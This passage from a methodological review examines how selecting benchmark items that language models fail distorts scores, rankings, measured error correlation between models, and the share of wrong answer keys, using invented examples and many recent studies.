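Llama-3.3's two scores differ only because they come from slightly different sets of items. When Llama-3.3 joins the panel, the 191 items that only it failed enter the benchmark. Its number of right answers stays at about 796, but the total number of items rises from 1,505 to 1,696.

The comparison probably understates the penalty. The other six models all answered those 191 items correctly, so a new model of Llama's ability would probably get most of them right. If it got 80% right, it would score about 56% on the published benchmark, nine points above Llama. On the other hand, the panel members' scores come from the same answers that the filter used, so any bad luck in those answers lowers their scores. This effect is probably small, since the models ran at temperature zero.

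Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used to select the items, gives a more direct measurement. Its score fell from 72.0% on the source pool to 59.0% on the published benchmark, while Gemma-4's fell from 73.9% to the same 59.0%. Huang and colleagues cite the tie as evidence that the filter preserved the ranking. But Qwen had about 50 fewer right answers than Gemma-4 on the source pool. The gap closed because Qwen had failed about 51 of the 969 deleted items, while Gemma-4, as a panel member, had failed none of them. On the published benchmark, 51 items amount to three percentage points. Gemma-4's original lead of 1.9 points may have been due to chance, but the filter would have erased it either way.

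The test also leaves close relatives of the held-out model in the panel used to select items. Gemma-4 stays in when Gemma-3 is held out, and Llama-3.1-405B stays in when Llama-3.3 is held out. Holding out a whole family at a time would better show how a model from a new developer performs.

Most importantly, this filter is mild. It keeps 64% of the items, and even if it had kept every item that Qwen failed, Qwen's score would have fallen only to 56%. Qwen's score fell 13 points out of a possible 16, which is good evidence that the difficulty is shared. It is weak evidence about rankings, because a filter that removes only items the whole panel gets right can do little to change them. In the invented pool, keeping items that at least one of seven models fails lowers an equally able newcomer's score from 72% to 63%. Keeping items that a single reference model fails lowers it to 45%.

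The same limit applies to *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024). Its filter used seven open models to remove easy items and items that models had probably seen in training, and the ranking of models barely changed. Both results are compatible with the instability that Phang and colleagues found, because their strongest filters lowered models' accuracy most of the way to chance.

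### One reference model and stronger newcomers

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) filtered 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges using a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and then tested stronger models. The filter was meant to remove questions that a model could answer from the options alone because the correct one sounds more like real law than the others. It showed Haiku only the options, in eight random orders, and dropped a question if Haiku chose the right option at least five times. This left 8,128 questions.

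The study gives scores without the question text for the kept items and for a sample of 200 dropped ones. Weighting these by the share of items kept and dropped gives an estimate for the whole examination, with a margin of roughly two points:

| Model, shown only the options | All questions (estimate) | Kept questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 60% | 51.5% | 9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 32.0% | 13 points |
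| Claude Haiku 4.5, the reference model | 40% | 20.4% | 19 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 25.7% | 13 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 24.4% | 14 points |

The filter worked nearly as intended on DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 32B, whose scores both fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Haiku started at about the same level as those two and ended four to five points lower, which is a fair estimate of the extra drop for the model used to filter the items. Sonnet comes from the same company as Haiku but fell no further than the unrelated models, so these results show no clear sign of a penalty for related models.

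The filter failed against the strongest models. GPT-5.6 still answered more than half of the kept questions correctly without seeing them. In November 2026, Ovcharov tested five more models and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 34.9%, while the other three were much closer to chance. Memory of the published examination is probably not the main cause, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did no better on questions whose hidden wrong options they could reproduce.

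Some of the difficulty transferred because models chose the same wrong options, the kind of agreement that Kim and colleagues measured on leaderboards. Haiku's choice on a kept question is usually wrong, so a model that agrees with it is usually wrong too. Across 12 models, agreement with Haiku correlated at 0.892 with the gap between a model's scores on dropped and kept questions. Much of that correlation came from Llama 3.1 8B, which answered A to 92% of the questions, and without it the correlation is 0.577. Part of the correlation is also unavoidable, because a model that chooses the right option can't agree with Haiku's wrong one. GPT-5.6's low agreement with Haiku may therefore reflect its ability more than a tendency to choose different wrong options.

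TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, is an older case of filtering with one model. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that the benchmark's developers discarded the questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then used the remaining ones as inspiration for more questions, which they did not filter. Two other GPT-3 models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, do significantly better on the unfiltered questions. The filtering may have penalized the whole GPT-3 family, or the filtered questions may be harder for all models. Testing unrelated models on both sets would help to decide between these explanations. The version of GPT-3 used for filtering is no longer available, so nobody can measure its score on a second run.

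### When related models help choose the items

If a model's own weaknesses affect its score, the scores of related models may change too. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models refuse requests that would violate medical ethics, includes a test of this. Its filter selects for success rather than failure, keeping a request only if at least two of five models correctly refused it. The filter should therefore favour the five model families it used: Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen.

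The researchers compared 15 models from those families with three from other families, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. On a safety scale from 1 to 10, the three outside models averaged 6.17. Claude models averaged 8.81, GPT 8.75, Qwen 6.27, Gemini 5.66 and DeepSeek 5.62. A test comparing the two groups model by model found no significant difference (p = 0.30).

Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT models scored well because they are safer, and the uneven pattern across families supports this conclusion. But three models from outside the filtering families are too few to rule out a bias. The estimated advantage for the filtering families was about 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 2.11, so the data are compatible with almost no effect and with a large one. Liu and colleagues also note that Claude Sonnet 4, which helped to filter the requests, scored below Claude Opus 4.1,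 which did not. This is weak evidence against a bias, because Opus may simply be better at refusing. A stronger test would be to run both groups of models on the requests that the filter rejected.

Language models also wrote the benchmark's conversations. In a separate, more carefully controlled analysis in the same paper, Liu and colleagues tested whether models do better on conversations written by their own family. They subtracted each model's average score and each question's average score before comparing. Gemini and Qwen models showed no significant difference, while Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by Claude. The reason is unclear, but the effect comes from which model wrote the conversations, not from the filter.

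*BenchBench* (2026), a study of tests written by language models, found that models scored measurably but usually only modestly differently on their own family's tests than on other families' tests. Neither study isolates the effect of keeping only failed items, but both suggest that family effects can vary a good deal between developers, so one family can lose a point even when the average effect is close to zero.

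### Shared difficulty and shared order

Several researchers have tested whether estimates of item difficulty depend on which models are used to make them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from 12 models, then removed each model in turn and estimated them again. The new estimates always correlated with the original ones at 0.91 or higher.

Each comparison uses 11 of the same 12 models on both sides, so that figure would be high even if the models had nothing in common. If each item's difficulty were just the average of 12 independent coin flips, one per model, the average of any 11 flips would still have a correlation of √(11/12), or about 0.96, with the average of all 12. The test shows that no single model dominates the estimates, but not that the estimates predict which items a new model will fail.

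*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) used a better comparison, with a panel of nine models. Removing one model typically changed an item's estimated difficulty by 0.08 to 0.12 on the scale of the one-parameter formula, where a shift of 0.1 changes a 50% chance of success by about 2.5 points. These shifts were small but 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as chance would produce if each item were equally difficult for all nine models. The paper does not identify the cause, but weaknesses specific to individual models would produce this result.

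A harder test is to predict results for model families that were not used to estimate difficulty. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) estimated item difficulties from 14 OpenAI, Llama and Google models, then tested one model each from the Mixtral, Qwen and Nova families. Items that were hard for the first group also tended to be hard for the new models, but the ranking of the new models was less dependable. A fixed subset of items, chosen because it separated the original models well, ranked the three new models perfectly in five cases but in roughly reverse order on two measures from TruthfulQA. Three models form only three pairs, so one or two close results can reverse much of the order. Still, items can be harder for every model without ranking new models correctly, and the original 14 models' scores showed no sign of the reversal.

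An item's difficulty should therefore transfer strongly when several unrelated models consistently fail it and the new model is no more capable than they are. The evidence from natural language inference and the Ukrainian examination suggests that even one reference model can be enough for difficulty to transfer to other models of similar ability. Transfer is weakest for much stronger new models and for items that were hard only because of one model's particular weakness. The ranking of closely matched models is the least reliable result, especially if some of them were used to select the items or if the filter has pushed all their scores close to chance.

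## What selection does to measured correlation between models

People often use one language model to check another's answers, or take a majority vote among several models. Both practices work only if the models make different mistakes, so researchers have tried to measure how many mistakes models share. Many of their figures come from benchmarks already filtered for difficulty. Filtering can change these figures a great deal, and how it changes them depends on the measure used.

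Three common measures are easy to confuse. The joint failure rate is the share of items that both models get wrong. Error correlation corrects this for how often each model fails. Among the items both models get wrong, the same-wrong-answer rate is the share on which they chose the same answer. On true-or-false items it is always 100%, because there is only one wrong answer.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) splits the joint failure rate, the share of items that two models both fail, into the overlap expected by chance, which is the product of their failure rates, and the extra overlap from correlation. A filter that keeps the items models fail raises both failure rates, so joint failure can rise even while the correlation falls.

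### Filtering with a third model

In the invented pool of 700 easy and 300 hard items, two equally able models, A and B, have 154 failures in common. If the filter uses a third equally able model, C, as its reference, it keeps the 70 easy and 210 hard items that C fails. A and B should fail together on 1% of those easy items and 49% of those hard ones, or 103.6 of the 280 (37%). Each fails 55% of the filtered set, so their error correlation there is (0.37 − 0.55²) / (0.55 × 0.45), or 0.27.

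To calculate the same-wrong-answer rate, suppose every item has three wrong options. On the easy items, wrong answers are spread evenly, so two failing models choose the same wrong option a third of the time. On the hard items, one tempting option attracts 80% of the wrong answers and the other two attract 10% each, so two failing models agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²).

| | Source pool | Items that C failed |
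|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each model | 28% | 55% |
| Joint failure rate | 15.4% | 37.0% |
| Error correlation | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| Same wrong answer when both fail | 65% | 66% |

A and B have not changed, but their joint failure rate more than doubled because filtering raised the share of hard items from 30% to 75%. The same-wrong-answer rate barely changed because 147 of the original 154 joint failures were on hard items. Their error correlation fell because it comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard items, and the filtered set is less mixed. If the filter kept only items that three reference models had all failed, 99% of them would be hard. A and B would fail 49% of those items together, but their error correlation would be only 0.01.

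In the source pool, B correctly answers 45% of the items that A gets wrong, so it could catch those errors. On the filtered set, it could catch only 33% of A's errors. The lower correlation there might mislead someone choosing a second model as a checker, because it suggests that B is more independent of A.

Filtering can also raise the correlation. Suppose a different pool has 950 easier items, which each model fails 5% of the time, and 50 harder items, which each model fails 90% of the time. The items that both A and B fail make up 4.3% of this pool, and the two models' error correlation is 0.41. Filtering keeps the items that C fails, about 47 easier and 45 harder. The items that both A and B fail make up 40% of this filtered set, and their correlation is 0.73. The correlation rises because harder items go from a twentieth of the pool to nearly half of the filtered set, so difficulty explains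 much more of the variation in the results.

With two classes of items, the correlation is highest when neither class dominates, and it approaches zero as either class disappears. In the first pool, the correlation peaks when about 40% of items are hard, and the filter raised the share of hard items past that point. In the second pool, the filter brought the share close to the peak. The rate at which A and B both fail rose in both pools, as it will whenever they are more likely to both fail on the items that C fails than on the average item.

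### Filtering with the models under comparison

The results are different if model A or model B is used to choose the items. If A is the only reference model, all its recorded answers on the filtered set are wrong. Its scores on that set are then all the same, so its correlation with any other model is undefined.

Suppose a benchmark builder keeps every item that at least one of A and B fails. In the invented pool, both fail 154 items, A alone fails 126 and B alone fails 126. The builder deletes the 594 that both got right. On the remaining 406 items, the joint failure rate is 38%, but the error correlation falls from 0.375 to −0.45. It turns negative because, with those 594 items gone, B is wrong on every item that A gets right.

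Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data. Two unrelated illnesses can appear negatively related among hospital patients because people with neither illness are less likely to be in hospital. After this kind of filtering, the correlation between two equally accurate models is minus the number of items each gets right divided by the number it gets wrong, here −126/280, so it can't be positive however similar the models are.

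The two real models compared earlier on BIG-Bench Hard, Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, show the same reversal. Deleting the 2,167 items that both got right raises their joint failure rate from 25% to 40% and changes their correlation from 0.24 to −0.43.

A larger panel weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose A and B belong to a panel of seven equally able models, and a filter keeps any item that at least one of them fails, as OpenTWBench's filter does. In the first invented pool, the correlation between A and B falls from 0.375 to 0.22, while the correlation between two equally able held-out models stays at about 0.38. A researcher who compared the two pairs on the filtered set could wrongly conclude that the panel was unusually diverse.

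### The same wrong answer on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues used two sets of questions, only one of which had been filtered by whether models failed them. The unfiltered set was MMLU, with data from Stanford's HELM leaderboard covering 71 models on 14,042 questions. Pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. The filtered set came from a Hugging Face leaderboard, with data covering 349 models on 12,032 questions. There, pairs agreed on 42% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 13% expected from random choices. The chance level is lower than on MMLU because most of the questions have ten options.

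*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) identifies the Hugging Face questions as MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. MMLU-Pro's developers removed many of the original MMLU questions because models could already answer them. According to *MMLU-Pro* (2024), this removed more than half of the original questions in business, history, psychology and a mixed category.

Agreement between models covered 40% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement on the leaderboard with unfiltered questions, and 34% on the one with filtered questions. These figures give no sign that filtering produced the shared wrong answers. But the leaderboards test different models, and their questions have different numbers of answer options, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect.

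The chance level assumes that every wrong option is equally attractive. If one of the three wrong options on each question attracted 75% of the errors, two models choosing independently would agree 59% of the time, almost exactly the average on HELM. Some pairs agree far more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, which were about 22% of the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Such tempting options are a much less plausible explanation for that pair's agreement.

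Kim and colleagues also found that models agreed more often if they came from the same company or, on Hugging Face, had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more. On HELM, their regression implies that two models from different companies would agree about 60% of the time if both had average accuracy, and 74% if both were one standard deviation above average. They take this as evidence that models converge on the same errors as they improve.

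That conclusion is less secure than the figures make it seem, because looking only at items both models miss selects for failure, and this selection becomes stricter as the models improve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 trap questions, on each of which every model independently has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer. On the other 900 questions, errors are spread evenly over three wrong options. Two weak models that each fail 40% of the ordinary questions will both miss 36 traps and 144 ordinary questions, and agree on 47% of their joint failures. Two strong models that each fail only 5% of the ordinary questions will both miss 36 traps and about two ordinary questions, and agree on 96%. Yet when both models miss a given question, the stronger pair is no more likely to agree than the weaker pair. Mistakes in the answer key could have the same effect as traps, because models that all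 give the right answer would all be marked wrong.

A third dataset in the study has no multiple-choice options. Twenty models rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and people rated 450 of the pairs. The researchers chose the résumés and jobs by grouping similar ones, without considering whether models failed on them. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This is strong evidence that models depart from the human ratings in similar ways, but an unusual human rating would also make every model seem wrong in the same direction.

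### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

A related study reached the same conclusion as Kim and colleagues about accurate models, with a different measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced CAPA, which counts agreement on right answers and on wrong ones, and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. It is calculated as

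(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same average accuracy would reach if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when observed agreement equals expected agreement, and 1 when the models always agree.

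Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups, both overall and within individual subject categories.

Both benchmarks were filtered based on model failure. MMLU-Pro's builders removed individual questions, while BIG-Bench Hard's builders kept whole tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. The similarities measured on these benchmarks aren't necessarily too high as a result. In the first invented pool, with the tempting options described above, filtering with C lowers CAPA from 0.33 to 0.30, but filtering could raise CAPA in other pools.

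A more serious difficulty is that better models can produce the same trend without becoming more alike on any given item. Suppose the models' failure rate on the easy items in the invented pool falls from 10% to 1%, while their failure rate on the hard items stays at 70%. Their error correlation rises from 0.375 to 0.59. They still fail independently within each class, but almost all their failures are now on the 300 hard items.

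Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain their result. They found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. In the invented pool, however, the correlation is zero among the easy items and zero among the hard ones. Comparing the two groups would show no difference, even though difficulty produces all of the correlation in the full pool.

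### Adding difficulty to the baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan tested the role of difficulty more directly. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. The new analysis covered 72 models on HELM's MMLU questions and 451 on MMLU-Pro. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Treat each answer option as a separate item. A model gets it right by choosing the correct option or by not choosing a wrong one.
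2. Fit a formula from item response theory that gives each model one ability, and each item a difficulty and a slope.
3. Subtract the predicted chance of success from the actual result, which is 0 or 1.
4. Correlate what is left over between each pair of models.

When Jo and colleagues treated every item as equally difficult, most pairs of models had strong positive correlations, as in the earlier studies. When they allowed difficulty to vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. Because the method treats each wrong option separately, it can also account for wrong options that every model tends to choose.

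The formula estimates item difficulty from the same models whose similarity is in question. If all the models share a blind spot, the formula will classify the affected items as hard and leave no correlation to explain. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting the formula to OpenAI's models alone. The leftover correlations between those models looked like noise. As the researchers added models from other companies, positive correlations appeared among the OpenAI models, because the added models correctly answered some items that had been hard only for OpenAI's.

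They found the same pattern with 57 small programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The forests looked independent when analysed alone but similar when the analysis included other kinds of program.

Jo and colleagues reach different conclusions about the two leaderboards. On HELM, a single ability describes the models well, but the models may be too alike for the method to detect what they share. On MMLU-Pro, a version with two abilities split the models into two clusters, which corresponded to developer and base model rather than to strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of real similarity. The clearer evidence comes from MMLU-Pro, the filtered benchmark, but its leaderboard also has more models from more varied sources, which makes such clusters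 easier to find.

### Low correlation with many shared errors

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true or false, and counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. They read each model's judgement in two ways, from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict truth from the model's internal activity. The study covers 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

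With one type of probe, both models accepted the same 9.1% of false claims. Independent errors would produce 5.4 points of this overlap, and correlation accounts for the other 3.7. In the models' own answers, the overlap was 13.3%, after an adjustment so that each model called claims true as often as its probe did. Correlation contributed 4.0 points of that, about the same as with the probes, so the probes shared fewer errors because of higher accuracy rather than more independent errors.

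The averages for four of the datasets show how differently the two measures can behave:

| Dataset | False claims that both probes accept | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry of Truth (simple factual statements) | 4.0% | 0.36 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 6.1% | 0.43 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 10.2% | 0.19 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about passages) | 11.4% | 0.23 |

TruthfulQA's developers filtered some of its questions against a version of GPT-3. The benchmark shows many shared errors and a low correlation, as the first invented pool did after filtering with C. But BoolQ shows nearly the same combination, and its questions come from web searches, without that kind of filter. The pattern on TruthfulQA could therefore have other causes, such as the subject matter or the probes' lower accuracy on difficult claims.

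Choosing the least correlated pair of models can also increase the number of shared errors. On Geometry of Truth, the least correlated pair jointly accepted 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On BoolQ, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. In both cases, the less correlated models were less accurate, and their extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, joint acceptance was slightly higher across families than within them.

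### Seeds, prompts and answer letters

Models share some errors for reasons unrelated to what they know. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Missing knowledge should produce such groups, because models that lack it should fail every question that needs it, but the way the test is run can produce similar ones.

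Ali first had single models answer the same questions 30 to 100 times. A model's knowledge does not change between runs, so it can't cause the model to get a group of questions right together in one run and wrong together in the next. In 12 tests with a fresh random seed (the starting number for a model's random choices) for every answer, Ali detected no such groups, though the method would often miss a small one. Groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared one seed, because the same random draw can push many answers towards the letter B at once. Groups also appeared when all the questions in a run followed the same worked examples, and one model copied the answer letters from those examples.

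The second experiment tested 24 models from ten families on 500 MMLU questions, asking each question four times with the options moved to different letters. After overall skill, the largest pattern in the results was related to the letter of the correct answer rather than the content of the question. This pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A in 81% of its replies to the questions in their original order. Without that model, the pattern was weaker but still present.

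Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions. This left a borderline excess, which disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of closely related models, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the excess may therefore reflect what related models share, but the evidence is weak.

Nobody had filtered these MMLU questions by model failure, but Ali's analysis left out the questions that all the models got right or all got wrong. This reduced the 500 questions to 460 in the original order and to 391 under the stricter scoring. A question with the same result for every model can't correlate with any other question, so leaving it out doesn't change the correlations between the remaining questions. But leaving out such questions would lower the correlations between models if those were calculated from the same reduced set.

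Filtering can also build a model's preference for certain answer letters into a benchmark. In the extreme case, a reference model always answers A on a four-option test. A filter that keeps only the items this model gets wrong removes every item whose correct answer is A. Any other model that always answers A then scores zero, down from 25% on a source pool with balanced answer letters. The two models' shared preference for A would look like a severe shared gap in knowledge.

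### From shared failures to thinking alike

It is tempting to read similar results on a hard benchmark as evidence that models reason in the same way. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. On a filtered benchmark, two models fail many of the same items.
2. If the models reached their answers in different ways, they would fail the same items no more often than their separate failure rates predict.
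3. They fail the same items more often than that.

Therefore the models reach their answers in similar ways.

The second premise is false. Of the items that C failed in the first invented pool, A and B both fail 37%, but their separate failure rates would give 30% if their failures were independent. The excess arises because some items are harder than others and each item is equally hard for all the invented models, which do no reasoning. A person and a calculator could both fail long multiplications more often than short ones for different reasons.

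The argument is even weaker if it relies only on its first premise, a high joint failure rate, because filtering raises that rate even for models with independent errors. If two models each fail 95% of a benchmark's items, they must fail together on at least 90% of them.

One could repair the second premise by comparing the models' agreement with the agreement their failure rates predict for items of the same difficulty. The results of Jo and colleagues show that this makes the third premise much harder to establish. Jo and colleagues also prove that if the baseline is flexible enough, some pattern of item-level success rates can explain the agreement between any set of models. The data alone therefore can't show how much of the agreement is due to similarity between the models. Researchers have to decide in advance which differences between items count as ordinary difficulty.

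If models find an item hard because they all learned from similar text, one researcher may call this shared difficulty and another a shared blind spot. How much the distinction matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants one model to catch another's mistakes only needs to know how often both models fail on the kind of items they will be used for. The cause matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model trained differently would help.

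### Shared errors without a filter

Defenders of the argument can reply that strong correlation also appears on items that nobody selected because models failed them, as in the HELM and résumé data. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent example. Students and lawyers wrote 1,084 questions, and legal reviewers rejected 42 of them for poor quality. No question was removed because models could answer it.

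The 15 models scored between 57.7% and 90.5% on the 305 multiple-choice questions. All 15 models were right on the same 95 questions, compared with about three if their results had been independent. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model, compared with about 98% if errors had been independent. Most of these gaps could still come from some questions being much easier than others.

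Manrique and colleagues also report that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM. If it is the share of failing models that chose a question's most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%. Even so, it suggests that most of the errors fell on a few tempting options.

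Correlated errors in numerical estimates are harder to attribute to difficulty alone. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. Across 105 pairs of models, the average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme values. Difficulty could explain why models make large errors on the same questions, but not why they all guess too high on one and too low on another. Possible mistakes in the answer key affected 5.5% of the questions and were not the main cause.

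The reply is therefore right that filters did not create shared errors, and the Fermi results suggest that models share some misconceptions. But the reply does not successfully defend the second premise, because unfiltered items also vary in difficulty. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the official label on 38 items in one set of sentence pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper notes that differences in item difficulty could also cause this clustering.

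A correlation between models on a filtered benchmark is not necessarily a good estimate of their correlation on other items. To measure a filter's effect, researchers need results for the same models on the source pool. Stanford AIMS Lab's table for Humanity's Last Exam has results only for questions that passed the filter. Even within that set, some correlations would be meaningless or undefined. The top-ranked system, which scored 52.2%, combines the answers of other models, so its errors depend on theirs by design. Two other systems have a recorded score of zero, so their results have no variation to correlate.

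## Wrong answer keys, disputed labels and narrowed content

So far, every answer key in the invented pool of 1,000 items has been correct. Real benchmarks contain answer-key errors, meaning items whose official answer is wrong or is not the only defensible one. Selecting items that models fail tends to keep these errors, because when the key differs from the true answer, every model that consistently gives the true answer always fails the item.

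Suppose the pool gains 20 simple items with wrong keys. Every model gives the true answer to all 20 and gets no credit for it. These items are 2% of the enlarged pool, but their share grows as the filter becomes stricter:

| An item stays if | Sound items kept | Items with wrong keys kept | Share with wrong keys | Score of a model that knows every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 98% |
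| At least 1 of 7 models fails it | 665 | 20 | 2.9% | 97% |
| One model fails it | 280 | 20 | 6.7% | 93% |
| Three models all fail it | 104 | 20 | 16% | 84% |
| Six models all fail it | 35 | 20 | 36% | 64% |

If a share e of the items in the source pool have wrong answer keys, and the filter keeps all of them but only a share s of the sound items, then items with wrong keys make up e / (e + s(1 − e)) of the filtered set. A filter that keeps a tenth of the sound items can therefore multiply a small error rate by nearly ten.

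The difficulty of these 20 items transfers perfectly but measures nothing. Rerunning the reference model or adding unrelated models does not remove items with wrong keys. Wrong keys also make models look more alike. On the items that three reference models all failed, two other models that are both marked wrong would give the same answer 66% of the time without the 20 items and 76% with them. The entire increase comes from both models giving the right answer and the key marking it wrong.

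The filter deletes an item with a wrong key if the key repeats a misconception that the reference model shares, because the model's answer is marked correct. Ambiguous items are an intermediate case. Suppose an item has two equally good answers and each model independently picks the official one half the time. A filter that keeps items one model fails will keep half of such items. If three models must all fail, it will keep only an eighth, not much more than the 10% of sound items that survive the same rule. A filter that requires every model to fail still keeps an ambiguous item if all the models prefer the reading that the key rejects.

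### Annotator agreement under stronger filters

Phang and colleagues could look for this effect in MNLI and SNLI because five crowdworkers had labelled each validation item. The datasets include an item only if at least three agreed, and the majority label is the answer key. When they filtered with stronger reference models, the remaining items had lower agreement. The items that AFLite removed in its first round had high agreement, whichever reference model it used. Stronger reference models did not consistently leave fewer items, so the size of the filtered set doesn't explain the trend.

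A majority label is less reliable when agreement is low. If each of five crowdworkers independently picks the right label 80% of the time, and all mistakes fall on the same wrong label, the majority is wrong for about 6% of items. At 60% accuracy, the majority is wrong for about 32%.

However, low agreement does not prove that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving items were hard enough for careless people to get wrong, ambiguous, or mislabelled. The fall in human accuracy on SNLI after AFLite filtering is consistent with all three explanations. They also doubt that combining different reference models would help, because filtering with each one they tried disproportionately kept low-agreement items.

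Disagreement can also be legitimate. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some people, including regulators, have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), who found that 20% of items across several datasets that ask this kind of question are significantly ambiguous. On such items, a model can learn from the training data which answer crowdworkers usually give, and then outscore people who report their own judgement. Its apparently superhuman understanding is partly skill at predicting the crowdworkers' usual answer.

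Phang and colleagues suggest measuring the disagreement on low-agreement items by collecting more labels and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers. Suppose 60% of people choose "neither" for a sentence pair and 40% choose "implies". A model that is 60% sure of "neither" and one that is 99% sure get the same credit under ordinary accuracy, whereas the proposed scoring would favour the first. This approach suits cases like the burrito but doesn't help with items whose key contains a plain mistake, or with the many benchmarks that have only one label per item.

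### What turns up among the items nearly every model fails

Two studies from 2026 inspected such items in ordinary exams, which had not been filtered for questions that models fail. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, then rechecked every question that at most one model had answered correctly. The answer key was wrong for two of these questions, both from a high-school exam from the Arkansas Council of Teachers of Mathematics. For one of them, the key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order.

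The other questions they rechecked had valid keys. Some were simply difficult, some depended on an image, and some needed a result from an earlier question that the models had not seen. A filter would have kept these too. The ones that need an earlier result are also useless as tests, because statistical knowledge can't supply a missing number. The check would have missed any wrong key that two or more models happened to match.

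In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) tested 60 models on 1,171 questions from sample exams of an international certification board. All 60 failed the same 15 questions. Most of these ask for the "best" or most appropriate option rather than an objectively correct one. Some have wrong options very close to the right one, and others need several steps of reasoning or specialist knowledge, such as knowledge of casino systems.

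One question asks which of four devices is a typical input device guaranteed to work with gaming devices: a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen or a joystick. The official answer is the touch screen, because phones, portable consoles and modern slot machines use one, though a joystick seems at least as defensible. Ul Haq and Cabot accept the official answer but concede that the other options make the question ambiguous.

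When 60 models all fail a question, lack of knowledge alone is unlikely to explain it. If they guessed independently on a four-option question, the chance of all 60 missing it would be about one in 31 million. The real models are not independent, since many are versions of one another, and some questions require two options. Still, when even the weakest models never choose the official answer, something is probably leading them all to other options. That could be a shared misconception, an ambiguous question or a wrong key, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which.

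### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong?

Humanity's Last Exam is especially prone to this problem because it combined a strict panel with questions that few people can check. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts to get questions past the panel had wrong keys, and all of those passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that got through, or 16%. The true figure is unknown, and human review followed, but the calculation shows that the benchmark could have many errors even if contributors were careful.

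The organisers' own estimate is close to that figure. Phan and colleagues report that experts from leading American universities audited 300 questions, and the question writers could respond to any objections. This audit found recurring problems, such as open-ended questions and answers that depended on rounded values. The organisers removed or revised similar questions and then audited another 300. From this second audit, they estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set's answers. With a sample of 300, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

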